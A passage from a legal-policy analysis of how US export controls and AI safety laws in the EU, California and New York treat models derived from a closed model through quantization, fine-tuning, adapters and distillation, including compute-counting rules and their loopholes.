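Pq is the easy case. Rounding P's weights does not give the file a new country of origin. Even if BIS accepted that Pq was a foreign-made item, nearly all its value would come from P.

Pf fits the idea of commingling well, perhaps better than the software its drafters had in mind. An ordinary program may contain an American library as a separate block of code, but when an engineer fine-tunes P and merges the result into one file, each altered weight is the sum of P's number and a foreign change to it. One counterargument is that BIS's definition of technology treats a modified design as a new item, but a new item can still have American content. The better reading is that Pf needs a new classification and that P's contribution remains American in the meantime.

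An adapter shipped without P's weights has no American share to calculate. It may still be a direct product, because training the adapter requires running P repeatedly. Whether that matters depends on the product test. A small file that matches no entry on the control list would fall outside the national security version of that test.

The word "immediate" matters most for S. P's answers are the immediate product of running P. S is the product of those answers, a larger amount of other text, some training software and many chips. On the ordinary meaning of the words, S is in the same position as the weather forecast. BIS could reply that S's makers used P specifically to produce S, and that the definition does not require them to hold a copy of P. That reply is more convincing when P takes part in the training itself. In some methods, S writes an answer, P scores it, and the training program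 adjusts S before it writes another. P then works much like a measuring instrument on a production line. The connection is much weaker if the laboratory bought a batch of answers and trained on them six months later.

Even if S were a direct product, most versions of the rule would not cover it, because they require the foreign product to match a listed entry and S's own training is far below the threshold of 4E091. The versions aimed at particular customers are different. One covers the direct products of any American technology or software on the control list, whether or not those products are listed themselves, if the customer is a designated Russian or Belarusian military buyer. With P listed, a sale of S to such a buyer could fall within that version.

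That sale might be covered anyway because of the chips that trained S. If BIS treats a data centre as a plant and its chips as major components, the chips' American technology would be enough for the Russian rule to apply. The rule would then apply equally to S, T, G and a model unrelated to P. BIS relied on a similar link to hardware in its special direct product rule for weights. The plant test can thus extend American jurisdiction to many foreign models, regardless of which models they were derived from.

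S probably has no American content either, because P's answers are not included in the finished file, and technology used to produce software does not count as part of that software. If officials classified S as technology, they could argue that it was "drawn from" P's answers, but only if those answers were themselves controlled technology, which is a separate and disputed question.

The direct product definition includes no percentage, so if S qualifies, the text gives no reason to exclude T, even though only a tenth as much of T's training used P's answers. A content calculation would at least reflect that difference.

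G's makers trained it on answers from S, so G is not an immediate product of P on any ordinary reading. An inventive lawyer could argue that G meets the plant test. If S were a direct product of P, and if a model that generates training data were "equipment" essential to G's production, then G would be the product of a major component that is itself a direct product. The definition of equipment does mention software, which gives the argument some support. But when BIS has wanted to cover more than a plant's output, it has said so in the rule. Two of the rule's versions for chipmaking machines cover a foreign machine if it merely *contains* a chip from a factory that meets the plant test. No general version has similar wording for something trained on a covered item's output.

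Even the inventive argument would not reach the next generation, because a model trained on G's answers would be a further step away. The argument would also be hard on G's makers, who might not know that S was trained on P's answers. The tests that depend on a seller's knowledge concern the customer, the destination or the use, and not knowing where a product came from does not take it outside the rule. BIS publishes a model certificate that suppliers can use to warn customers that an item may be covered. Signing is voluntary, and a laboratory that had trained S on P's answers without disclosing it would have good reason not to sign.

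### Why price is a poor measure of weights

For goods, market value is a rough but usable measure of how much the United States contributed. A foreign aircraft with $20 million of American engines has a larger American contribution than one with $20,000 of American bolts, and companies have invoices showing what the parts cost. Closed weights often have no invoice because their developers sell answers or subscriptions, not the weights themselves.

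Suppose the maker of Pf, a Brazilian company, did pay $40 million for a licence to P's weights. If it expects to earn $100 million from Pf, the American share is 40 percent and Pf is subject to the EAR everywhere. If it expects to earn $200 million, the share is 20 percent and Pf is exempt outside the embargoed countries. The sales forecast alone changes the result, although Pf contains just as much of P and can do the same things in both cases. BIS could challenge the forecast, but the dispute would be about Brazilian demand for legal software, while BIS's concern is what the weights can do.

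The regulations allow companies to use other methods, including production costs, only when they cannot establish a reliable market price. If cost is measured by computation, P's $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations make up 99.97 percent of the total behind Pf, and the fine-tuning makes up the rest. One permitted method therefore gives 20 percent and another gives nearly 100. The cost method seems closer to what an official would want to know, even though it is only a fallback.

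The calculation would give an even stranger result for S. If BIS did count P's answers as American content, the laboratory paid $3 million for them, and S was worth $60 million, the American share would be 5 percent, although 40 percent of S's training operations used those answers. T's makers would have bought a tenth as much, so T's share would be 0.5 percent. Both models would be exempt by a wide margin. An API price reflects what it costs to produce an answer and what customers will pay for it, but what a student model learns from the answer may be worth far more than either.

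A deeper problem is that model weights can be copied. The de minimis rule is based on the assumption that a small American part matters less once it is inside a large foreign product, which is fairly sensible for a sensor soldered into a car. But if a company puts Pf inside an expensive hospital records system, a customer who can access the file can copy it out with all the model's capabilities intact.

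BIS has already closed part of this gap for software bundled with hardware. *De Minimis U.S. Content in Foreign Made Items* (2008) revised the calculation, and under the current text a company can use the bundled-software exemption only for lightly controlled programs. The company must assess more sensitive software separately, so installing it in an expensive robot would not lower the calculated percentage of controlled content. There is no equivalent safeguard for software incorporated into other software.

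The simplest fix would be to add weights to the list of items with no lower limit. The controls would then cover Pf whatever its price. They would also cover a merged model in which P's weights counted for one percent of the average, and officials would have to decide whether they wanted that. The change would not affect S unless officials also decided that a student model incorporates its teacher.

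### The objection from allies

Foreign governments have never fully accepted that American law can apply to a product once it is in their territory. In 1982 the European Community protested that international law lets a state regulate only what happens on its own soil and what its own nationals do, so the United States could not regulate a turbine built in Scotland by a British company. It argued that technology does not keep a nationality when it moves abroad. It also objected that the United States was changing the terms of contracts European companies had already signed.

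Washington's answer was partly that the manufacturers had consented, since many had signed licences agreeing to respect American export law and nobody had forced them to use American designs. Defenders of the rules also argue that if the rules had no reach abroad, a company could avoid almost any control by moving the last stage of production across a border. The United States can also enforce the rules without foreign courts, by cutting off a company's access to American goods and technology.

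This answer is strong for Pq and Pf, because their makers asked for P's weights and could read the conditions before accepting them. It is weaker for S, because buying answers through a customer account is not much like licensing a turbine design. G's maker never consented to any conditions. Requiring a French laboratory to get an American licence because one of its data suppliers had once used P would be a larger claim than the one the Europeans rejected in 1982.

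Broad controls can also harm relations with allies and reduce American sales, as Cremean (2025) points out in *AI Export Controls* when arguing for narrow rules on AI software. Companies can also avoid the American input. A Brazilian company that does not want the US government to have control over its products can now fine-tune a Chinese open-weight model instead of licensing P, which would leave the United States with less influence over the result.

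BIS has sometimes compromised in chipmaking. Under one provision, any American content is enough to bring certain lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, under US export controls when they are bound for advanced chip production. The provision does not apply if the country that first exports the machine also controls it. Japan added the equipment to its own list in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so in September 2024. A similar exemption for weights would let an allied government take over the licensing of models made in its territory if it also controlled them.

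## Controls that count the ancestor's training compute

Under the general rules, S mostly escapes control. The January 2025 rule closed part of this gap by adding the teacher's training compute to the student's total, so a small model could cross the threshold because of the model it had learned from. No government has produced a more detailed answer on derived models. BIS has since repealed the rule, but its text shows how much a drafter has to decide.

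### The threshold and what counted towards it

Entry 4E091 covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with $10^{26}$ or more operations. BIS defined parameters as any values learned during training, and it required a licence to send those of a covered model to any country. It would presume approval for eighteen allied destinations, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, and denial everywhere else. A licence exception let companies based in the United States or the eighteen destinations keep listed weights in most of the world if they met certain security standards, but not in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

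BIS used training compute as a proxy for capability, arguing that, for a given architecture, models trained with more operations generally perform better. It set the threshold at $10^{26}$ operations because weights below that level were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models, so controlling them would have achieved little. Experts across the government expected the next generation of models, above the threshold, to make dangerous activities considerably easier. BIS acknowledged that better measures of capability might appear and said it would consider them.

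Under Technical Note 2 to the entry, which defines an operation, the count starts with a model's first training and includes everything after it, such as fine-tuning, but excludes data collection and curation. Pf's total is therefore $3 \times 10^{26}$ plus $10^{23}$, or $3.001 \times 10^{26}$. Its maker could not present it as a new model trained with only $10^{23}$ operations. Further training only adds to the total, so it could not take a listed model off the list.

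Pq is almost as clearly controlled. Rounding P's weights adds no training, but the rounded weights still belong to a model trained with $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations. The notes to the entry do not mention quantization, but a separate note on foreign-made weights does. Under that note, quantizing a foreign model did not remove it from control, so it would make little sense for quantizing an American model to do so.

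An adapter shipped without P's weights might also have needed a licence, because its values were learned during training and are parameters of Pf, a model above the threshold. An exporter could argue that the adapter is separate from Pf and took only $10^{23}$ operations to train. But the broader reading is probably right, because if part of a model's weights did not count as its parameters, a company could avoid the entry by sending the file in two halves.

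### Adding the teacher's operations

Technical Note 3 is the part that deals with distillation. To apply it, the exporter of a student model first works out what share of the training operations used unpublished data from a single other model. If the share is ten percent or less, the exporter counts only the student's own training. Above ten percent, the exporter adds the operations that the teacher spent generating the data. If the teacher's weights are also unpublished, the exporter adds all the operations that went into training the teacher. For a student above the ten percent line with an unpublished teacher, the total is

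$$C_{\text{student}} = \text{own training} + \text{generating the data} + C_{\text{teacher}}$$

Working this out for S takes three more assumptions: P has a trillion weights, S has 100 billion, and S's makers used each piece of P's text once. By the $6ND$ formula, the $2 \times 10^{24}$ operations that S spent on P's text correspond to about 3.3 trillion tokens. Generating a token needs only the forward pass, about $2N$ operations, so P used roughly $6.7 \times 10^{24}$ to write them. That is more than the whole of S's own training, because P is ten times as large. It still makes little difference to the result:

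$$5 \times 10^{24} + 6.7 \times 10^{24} + 3 \times 10^{26} \approx 3.12 \times 10^{26}$$

S is therefore on the list, with a total about sixty times the compute its makers used to train it. T's total does not increase, because only 4 percent of its training used P's text.

For G, the exporter has to decide whether S's total already includes P's. The rule against double counting suggests that it does. In BIS's example, model A helps to train B and C, which both help to train D, and the exporter adds A's training to D's total once. A never generated any data for D, so its operations can only count toward D's total through B and C. By the same logic, P's operations count toward G's total through S, even though nobody who worked on G used P.

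| Model | Operations counted | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| P | 3×10²⁶ | Yes |
| Pq | 3×10²⁶ | Yes |
| Pf | 3.001×10²⁶ | Yes |
| S | about 3.12×10²⁶ | Yes |
| T | 5×10²⁴ | No |
| G | about 3.17×10²⁶ | Yes |

The ten percent test applies to each link separately, so the ancestor's compute is not reduced along the chain. Suppose each new model spends 40 percent of its training on its predecessor's unpublished output. Multiplying the percentages puts P's share at roughly 16 percent in G, 6.4 percent in the next model and about 2.6 percent in the one after that. P's full $3 \times 10^{26}$ would count toward the total for each of these models, but none of it counts toward T's, even though T learned 4 percent directly from P.

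### How small changes alter the result

The note depends on whether someone has published the data or the teacher's weights. Changing one fact at a time gives very different totals for S and G.

| Changed fact | S | G |
|---|---|---|
| S's makers publish its weights | Not controlled, because published | 5.7×10²⁴, not on the list |
| The answers from P that S trained on were already published | 5×10²⁴, not on the list | 1.07×10²⁵, not on the list |
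| Only 9.9 percent of S's training used P's answers | 5×10²⁴, not on the list | 1.07×10²⁵, not on the list |

If S's makers post its weights online, G's exporter still counts the operations S used to generate G's training data, but not those used to train S. P's operations were part of S's training, so they are excluded too. A laboratory could therefore keep its model's training compute out of later models' totals by publishing the weights. A company without a licence to send S to a customer in Brazil could have posted the weights online for anyone to download, including customers in Brazil. BIS was aware of this in general terms, since the rule's guidelines for approved data centres expressly left developers free to publish weights, data or code.

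Publishing P's answers has a similar effect on S. A sensible reason for ignoring published data is that the web is full of text written by AI models, and nobody who trains on it can trace every source. But the same exemption would cover a laboratory that bought three trillion tokens from P and posted them on an open website before training on them. Its rivals could then use the dataset too, and P's developer might sue, but the laboratory would not need an export licence because of P.

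A student's total jumps at the ten percent line, from $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations at 9.9 percent to more than $3 \times 10^{26}$ at 10.1 percent. To get S down to ten percent while keeping all of P's text, its makers would have to quadruple its training compute, from $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations to $2 \times 10^{25}$. They would need less compute if they used less of P's text and picked the most useful answers.

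Many laboratories would stay well below the line because they fine-tune a finished base model, which is how Alpaca and Vicuna were made. Suppose a laboratory takes a base model trained with $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations and spends another $10^{23}$ fine-tuning it on P's answers. Technical Note 2 counts both stages, so P's answers account for about 2 percent of the total. This is probably the most serious gap in the note, because it measures P's contribution by the computation spent on those answers, but a short final stage can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

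BIS treated checkpoints and fine-tuned versions of a model as the same teacher, so a laboratory could not stay under the threshold by splitting its purchases between P and Pf. Under the next sentence of the note, if a student learned from several closed models and they supplied the data for more than ten percent of its training, the exporter adds only the training operations of the largest. BIS did not specify whether each teacher must pass ten percent or whether all of them count together. If each must pass it alone, a laboratory could do 99 percent of its training on the output of eleven unrelated closed models, with 9 percent from each, and add nothing to its total. If they count together, T's total would include P's operations as soon as T's makers took another 7 percent from a different closed model.

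### Small students and secret totals

BIS designed the note to catch models like S, but its wording also covers models that seem harmless. Suppose a company in Ohio trains a spam filter with $10^{18}$ operations, less than an hour's work for one Nvidia H100 chip, entirely on unpublished sample messages generated by P. The filter's total would be just over $3 \times 10^{26}$, and the company would need a licence or an exception to send it to a branch office abroad. The note sets no minimum for the student's own training compute, though BIS could easily have added one, for example by excluding students whose own training used fewer than $10^{24}$ operations.

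A student could also need a licence when its teacher did not. A closed American model trained with $9.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations would be just below the threshold, so its developer could send the weights to most countries without a licence. A student that spent $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations of its own and took 40 percent of its training from that model would have a total above $10^{26}$ and would be on the list, even if it performed worse than its teacher at everything. This happens because the exporter adds the teacher's operations to the student's. If the exporter used only the larger of the two figures, the student would pass the threshold only if one of them did so by itself.

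Reinforcement learning makes the count even harder. The model writes many answers during training, and a program rewards the better ones. Most of the training data is then the model's own unpublished text, which on a literal reading makes the model its own teacher. The double-counting rule prevents its training compute from being counted twice, but the operations used to generate the answers would probably count, and they can exceed those used for the training itself.

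The exporter would have to find all these figures. S's makers know how much of P's text they used, but they would have to guess how many operations it took to train P, because developers of closed models often keep this secret. G's makers would need to know the same about S, and also that S was trained on P's text. The note applies regardless of what the exporter knows, and it gives no method for estimating a missing figure. A company that had used a leading closed model heavily would have had to assume that its student model was on the list.

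BIS did not explain Technical Note 3 when it introduced the entry, but the purpose is fairly clear. A threshold based only on a model's own training would have let a developer distil a controlled model into a student trained with little compute and export that. Oddly, the rule still allowed P's answers to be sold freely. BIS said it was imposing no new restrictions on access to models through an *application programming interface* (API), the connection through which customers' software sends prompts and receives answers. The conditions for approved data centres guarded against theft of the weights through such connections. An operator had to cap the rate of output, and any connection fast enough to leak the weights within six months had to be a narrow, reviewed API. Such a cap protects P's weights but does not prevent distillation, because S's makers need only ordinary answers at an ordinary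 rate.

### Models built on published weights

Note 1 to the entry confirmed that published weights were not controlled and extended the exemption to models built from them. BIS wanted people to be free to adapt open-weight models, which small companies and independent researchers use for work that leading developers do not do. The exemption ended if the additional training exceeded the higher of $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations and 25 percent of "the training 'operations' defined in Note 2". The two limits are initially equal if the percentage applies to the basic threshold of $10^{26}$ operations.

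The regulation sets the fixed limit at $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, but BIS gave it as $2 \times 10^{25}$ in its introduction to the same rule, and some secondary accounts give other figures. A company that added $2.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations to a published model would be exempt under the regulation's text but not under the introduction. The regulation's figure is the better one because the regulation is the operative part of the rule.

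The 25 percent limit is harder to settle because the entry has both a Note 2 and a Technical Note 2, and the limit could refer to either. Technical Note 2 defines operations in general, so the limit would be a quarter of the operations used to train some model, but the note doesn't identify which one. Note 2 describes a specific number, the operations needed to match the best published model. Suppose a company starts from a published model trained with $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations and adds $4 \times 10^{25}$. If the limit is a quarter of the original model's training, it is $5 \times 10^{25}$ and the new model is exempt. If the limit is a quarter of the number in Note 2, and that number is $1.2 \times 10^{26}$, the limit is $3 \times 10^{25}$ and the company needs a licence.

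BIS was clearer elsewhere in the rule, where a condition let approved data centres fine-tune listed models up to 25 percent of "the training operations of the original AI model" (AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, a plain-text copy in an online archive of AI policy documents). BIS could have used that wording in Note 1 but didn't, so Note 1 probably referred to the number in Note 2, which would have let the allowance grow as published models improved.

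It is also unclear how Note 1 fits with Technical Note 3. If a company fine-tunes a published model heavily on P's answers, its additional training might be only $10^{24}$ operations, well within the allowance. But if "operations" has the same meaning throughout the entry, and P's text makes up more than ten percent of the total, the additional training might include P's $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations and end the exemption.

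### An exemption that grows as open models improve

Note 2 exempted any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model. The calculation of this number assumed the most efficient published training methods and measured ability by a combination of common benchmarks. The threshold was therefore $10^{26}$ operations or this number, whichever was higher. BIS reasoned that nobody who could download a better model would bother to steal a weaker one. To give exporters some certainty, it added that the number should not fall when training methods improved, so the threshold could only rise.

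In its introduction, BIS described this as an exemption for closed models less powerful than the best open one, but the text of Note 2 compares the number of training operations. Depending on how efficiently its developer used computation, a closed model could therefore exceed $E$ while being worse than the best open model, or stay below $E$ while being better.

When BIS issued the rule, it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, so the exemption probably had little effect. In late 2026, the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. BIS observed that leading developers were increasing their training compute by several multiples a year. If compute grows fourfold a year, it grows by a factor of about 1.4 in three months. If the best open-weight model is three months behind, in training compute as well, $E$ would be about 70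 percent of the compute used by the newest closed models. The entry would then cover the latest release or two from a handful of companies, and would stop covering each model within months.

The exemption would also have worked badly with Technical Note 3. If $E$ reached $3.1 \times 10^{26}$, P, Pq and Pf would fall below it and become free to export. S and G, at $3.12 \times 10^{26}$ and $3.17 \times 10^{26}$, would stay on the list because their totals include P's operations as well as their own. If $E$ reached $4 \times 10^{26}$, all five would be free to export.

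Nobody could have calculated $E$ very precisely. BIS expected exporters to rely on its guidance, on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or on a formal ruling. It is especially hard to say whether distillation counts as one of the most efficient published methods. If it does, matching the best open model might take a small fraction of the operations its developer needed, because the operations used to train a published teacher would not count. $E$ could then stay below $10^{26}$, and the exemption would have no effect.

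### Chips as the link to foreign models

S and G come from foreign laboratories, so listing them would have had no effect without American jurisdiction. BIS established that jurisdiction through a new version of the direct product rule, section 734.9(l). Under the text in AGORA, a foreign-made model was subject to the EAR if it matched entry 4E091 and came from a plant abroad, and either the plant or one of its major components was itself subject to the EAR and listed under certain advanced computing entries. BIS regarded the chips and servers in a data centre as major components. The rule applied regardless of the model's destination.

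P therefore helped to put S on the list, but the United States had authority over S because of the chips that trained it. A French model trained from scratch with $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations on the same chips would have been in the same position. If S's makers had used chips outside American jurisdiction, this version of the rule would not have applied, even if they had admitted to copying P. Such chips were hard to find, because the January 2025 rule also extended American jurisdiction over advanced foreign-made chips to every destination, if their makers had used listed American technology or software.

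BIS reasoned that training above $10^{26}$ operations is impossible without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with American technology. This reasoning held for models trained from scratch, but much less for S, whose own training took a sixtieth of the compute used to train P and could have run on a modest number of older or unlisted chips over a longer period. It was therefore weakest for the distilled models that Technical Note 3 had added to the list.

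Under a note to section 734.9(l), foreign-made models in 4E091 included those further trained or modified by "fine-tuning, quantization, or other techniques". BIS explained that later work on unlisted hardware would not affect jurisdiction. If the French developer trained its model on listed chips and then quantized it on an office computer, the smaller file stayed under the EAR. Without the note, the developer could have argued that the office computer had produced that file.

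The note covered models first produced abroad, so it did not apply to P. If a Brazilian company had fine-tuned P on unlisted chips, American jurisdiction over Pf would have rested on P's origin and on the new file's share of American content, which depends on a sales forecast. American control over a fine-tuned French model could therefore have been more secure than over a fine-tuned American one.

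### Non-enforcement and repeal

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind the rule and that officials had orders not to enforce it, so nobody ever had to apply Technical Note 3 to a real model. The announcement did not repeal the rule. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect. Senator Elizabeth Warren had requested the decision the previous November, according to the law firm Pillsbury. GAO also concluded that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress. The control on S was therefore part of American law for eighteen months but was never enforced.

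In June 2026 the department restricted two of Anthropic's models without counting compute this way. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted that if the models themselves were the controlled items, it would be the first time Commerce had treated a model, and not just its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

The formal repeal came in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the interim final rule of 19 November. It removed entry 4E091, as Morrison Foerster confirm, but kept the worldwide reach of the direct product rule for advanced chips. Section 734.9(l) covered only models in entry 4E091, so it no longer applies to anything. BIS is accepting comments on the interim rule until 19 January 2027.

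The new controls apply to chips and rented computing power, and they include no new entry for weights to replace the old one. BIS had said since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Now an overseas data centre may need a licence if it provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit.

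If a Chinese laboratory rented a thousand H100s in Malaysia for five months to train S, the data centre would exceed the limit, whether or not S had learned from P. The laboratory could train the same model with 500 chips over ten months and keep the data centre below the limit, as long as that data centre and any others linked to it had few other customers of that kind.

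## Judging each derived model as a new model

The November 2026 limits on rented computing power do not depend on which earlier model a model was derived from. A control on weights could work the same way, requiring a licence only for models whose own properties met a test.

### The case for ignoring ancestry

Governments control weights to keep dangerous abilities from certain recipients, and a recipient gains only the abilities of the model it receives. A spam filter trained entirely on messages generated by P is no more useful to a foreign army than any other spam filter, yet the January 2025 rule would have put it on the control list. A rule based on descent from P would also not cover a model trained from scratch by a French laboratory, which could be better than P at finding software flaws.

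Judging the finished model also avoids much of the difficulty of proving what it was derived from, and a laboratory would gain nothing by hiding the source of its training data. No one would have to decide how many generations of derived models a control should cover, because each new model would be judged separately.

One objection is that a weak copy may be easy to strengthen. A company could fine-tune P until it failed every question about pathogens, export it as harmless, and leave the buyer to restore the ability with a little more training. A fair test would therefore have to measure what a model could do after easy modification, which is harder than measuring what it does on delivery.

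Training compute cannot provide this test for derived models. Pq had no training of its own, so its total is either zero, which is absurd, or P's $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, which makes the test depend on ancestry again. The $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations that trained S are a poor measure of how much it learned from P. Caputo (2025) warned more generally in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that compute thresholds would lose their value if developers found other ways to improve models, such as longer reasoning at the time of use. A rule that ignored ancestry would have to measure abilities directly.

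### Safety laws as a drafting guide

Legislators and officials writing AI safety rules have already had to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. Four of their texts are useful here, though none is an export control. They require developers to do things such as assess risks and report incidents, but do not restrict which countries may receive the weights.

Inheritance therefore has different effects under safety laws and export controls. If a safety law treats Pf as the same model as P, Pf's maker usually escapes the duties, because P's developer already has them. Under an export control, treating Pf as P would mean that Pf needs a licence too. In applying the four texts, we assume that a company other than the original developer made each derived model and sells it in the jurisdiction concerned.

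### The European one-third rule

The European Union's AI Act places basic duties, such as documentation, on providers of *general-purpose* models, and heavier ones on providers of models with *systemic risk*. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is normally general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore systemic risk. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has had the power to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), which covers that summer's amendments to the Act, still gives $10^{23}$ as the lower threshold.

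A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute. A third of P's training compute is $10^{26}$ operations, a thousand times what it took to make Pf. Pf therefore still counts as P, and so does Pq, which needed no training. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission expects modifiers to become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

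If a modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of $10^{25}$, or about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$. A company that spent $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations fine-tuning P would become a provider if P's developer kept P's training compute secret, but not if the developer disclosed it.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the one-third threshold applies only to downstream companies, and that the original developer's own later work remains part of the same model. The guidelines mention distillation, quantization and merging in this context. If P's developer distilled a small student from P, the student would apparently count as P unless its training amounted to a new large pre-training run. A similar student from an outside laboratory would be a new model.

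S, T and G are new models because their makers trained them from scratch. To see whether they have systemic risk, the makers add the operations used to generate unpublished training data, but not those used to train the teacher. On the earlier assumptions about model sizes, P spent $6.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations writing S's training text, so the total for S is

$$5 \times 10^{24} + 6.7 \times 10^{24} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{25}$$

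S is just over the threshold. T and G each come to about $5.7 \times 10^{24}$ and fall below it, T because it used less of P's text and G because S is a smaller model that needs less compute to generate text. But because the count includes text that the makers threw away, T would also cross the threshold if its makers had kept only one in ten of P's answers. S's makers would have to guess P's size, and S exceeds the threshold by less than the 30 percent error that the guidelines allow.

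The Commission's general principle is to count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. P's training plainly contributed to S's capabilities, yet the guidelines exclude it. They count the training behind any weights that a developer merges or uses as a starting point, but mostly not the training behind a model whose outputs the developer uses. The one-third rule fits merging badly, because a company could average P with another model of the same size and training without doing any training itself, although the merged model's total would be $6 \times 10^{26}$.

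The original model still matters after a modifier has passed the one-third mark. If the original had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version also has high-impact capabilities. The new provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can then avoid the heavier duties if it shows that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

### California's class of derivatives

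The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, defined a *covered model* as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a cost above $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model would have produced another covered model if it took at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill also defined *covered model derivatives*, which included exact copies, copies changed in ways other than fine-tuning, copies combined with other software, and copies with less fine-tuning than that.

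Pq would have been a derivative because rounding is a change other than fine-tuning. The drafters surely meant to include Pf too, but the bill defined a fine-tuned derivative as one whose fine-tuning took no more than $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. At an assumed $3 an hour for each chip, Pf's fine-tuning cost about $200,000, so the definition, read literally, left out Pf and nearly all other ordinary fine-tunes. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, took the more sensible view that a fine-tune had to reach the operations threshold "to become non-derivative". S, T and G were outside both classes because none of them is a copy of P and their own training used far fewer than $10^{26}$ operations.

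Under the fine-tuning threshold, a model's status depended partly on the model it was derived from. Fine-tuning P with $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations would have produced a covered model, but training a model from scratch with the same number of operations would not have. Under the European rule, the fine-tuned model would still count as P, because a third of P's compute is much more than $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations.

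SB 1047 would have made P's developer responsible for much of what happened to P's derivatives. Before training P, the developer would have had to plan tests that covered the risks of later modifications. The bill also required it to take reasonable care that derivatives would not cause mass casualties or comparable harm. One company could then have tested for a whole family of models. In his veto message, Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. That objection is also a reason to judge models by ability rather than by compute or descent.

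California's next law, *California SB 53* (2025), dropped the separate class of derivatives. In force since January 2026, it defines a *frontier model* as a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". Pq and Pf are frontier models under this definition because P's training counts. But the law's duties fall on a *frontier developer*, which must have used that much computing power itself. The makers of Pq and Pf did not, so they probably have no duties under it. An export control could use the same definition of a model without this gap, since it would apply to the file regardless of who trained it.

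SB 53 has no distillation clause, and S, T and G fall below its threshold. The legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier might pose catastrophic risks in future and could then require new legislation. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, considering whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered.

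The law also relies on resemblance when a developer updates its own model. It requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but the earlier report is enough for smaller changes. Large developers explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide which changes are substantial.

### New York's distillation clause

New York came closest to addressing distillation in law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, originally covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a cost above $100 million, and models distilled from them at a cost above $5 million. It defined knowledge distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

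This definition depended on both a model's ancestry and a test of the finished model. It would have excluded the spam filter, however much the filter learned from P. S cost about $10 million to train at $3 per chip-hour, so it would have been a frontier model if its abilities were similar to P's. T would also have been a frontier model on that condition, because the clause set no minimum share of training data. The bill did not specify how to measure similarity. The clause covered only students of models above the main threshold, so it stopped after one generation and excluded G.

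Even so, S's makers might have had no duties under the law. The duties fell on *large developers*, a category that required spending more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A laboratory whose only frontier model was S would have spent a tenth of that. In practice the clause would mainly have stopped leading companies from avoiding the law by distilling large models into smaller ones.

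New York has since removed the distillation clause. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the original article and adopted a definition almost identical to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the amended act covers them.

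| Model | EU guidelines | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | RAISE Act as first passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pq | Still P | Derivative of P | Frontier model | Frontier model, through P's training |
| Pf | Still P | Derivative, though the wording is doubtful | Frontier model | Probably a frontier model, through P's training |
| S | New model, presumed to have systemic risk | Not covered | Not covered | Frontier model if similar to P in ability |
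| T | New model below the systemic-risk threshold | Not covered | Not covered | Frontier model if similar to P in ability |
| G | New model below the systemic-risk threshold | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

### The cost of testing every variant

All four texts treat at least some variants as continuations of their parents, largely because judging each variant as a new model is expensive. The Commission wanted a test that companies could apply easily and that would spare most people who adapt models. Suppose a thorough assessment of dangerous abilities costs $300,000, more than the computing power used to make Pf. If 200 companies with access to P each made ten versions a year, testing them all would cost $600 million, about as much as training P at $3 per chip-hour. Most of that money would go to confirming that the variants had much the same abilities as P.

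Let $c$ be the cost of a test, $p$ the chance that a variant would get a different result from its parent, and $L$ the loss from wrongly giving it the parent's status. A new test is worth paying for when

$$pL > c$$

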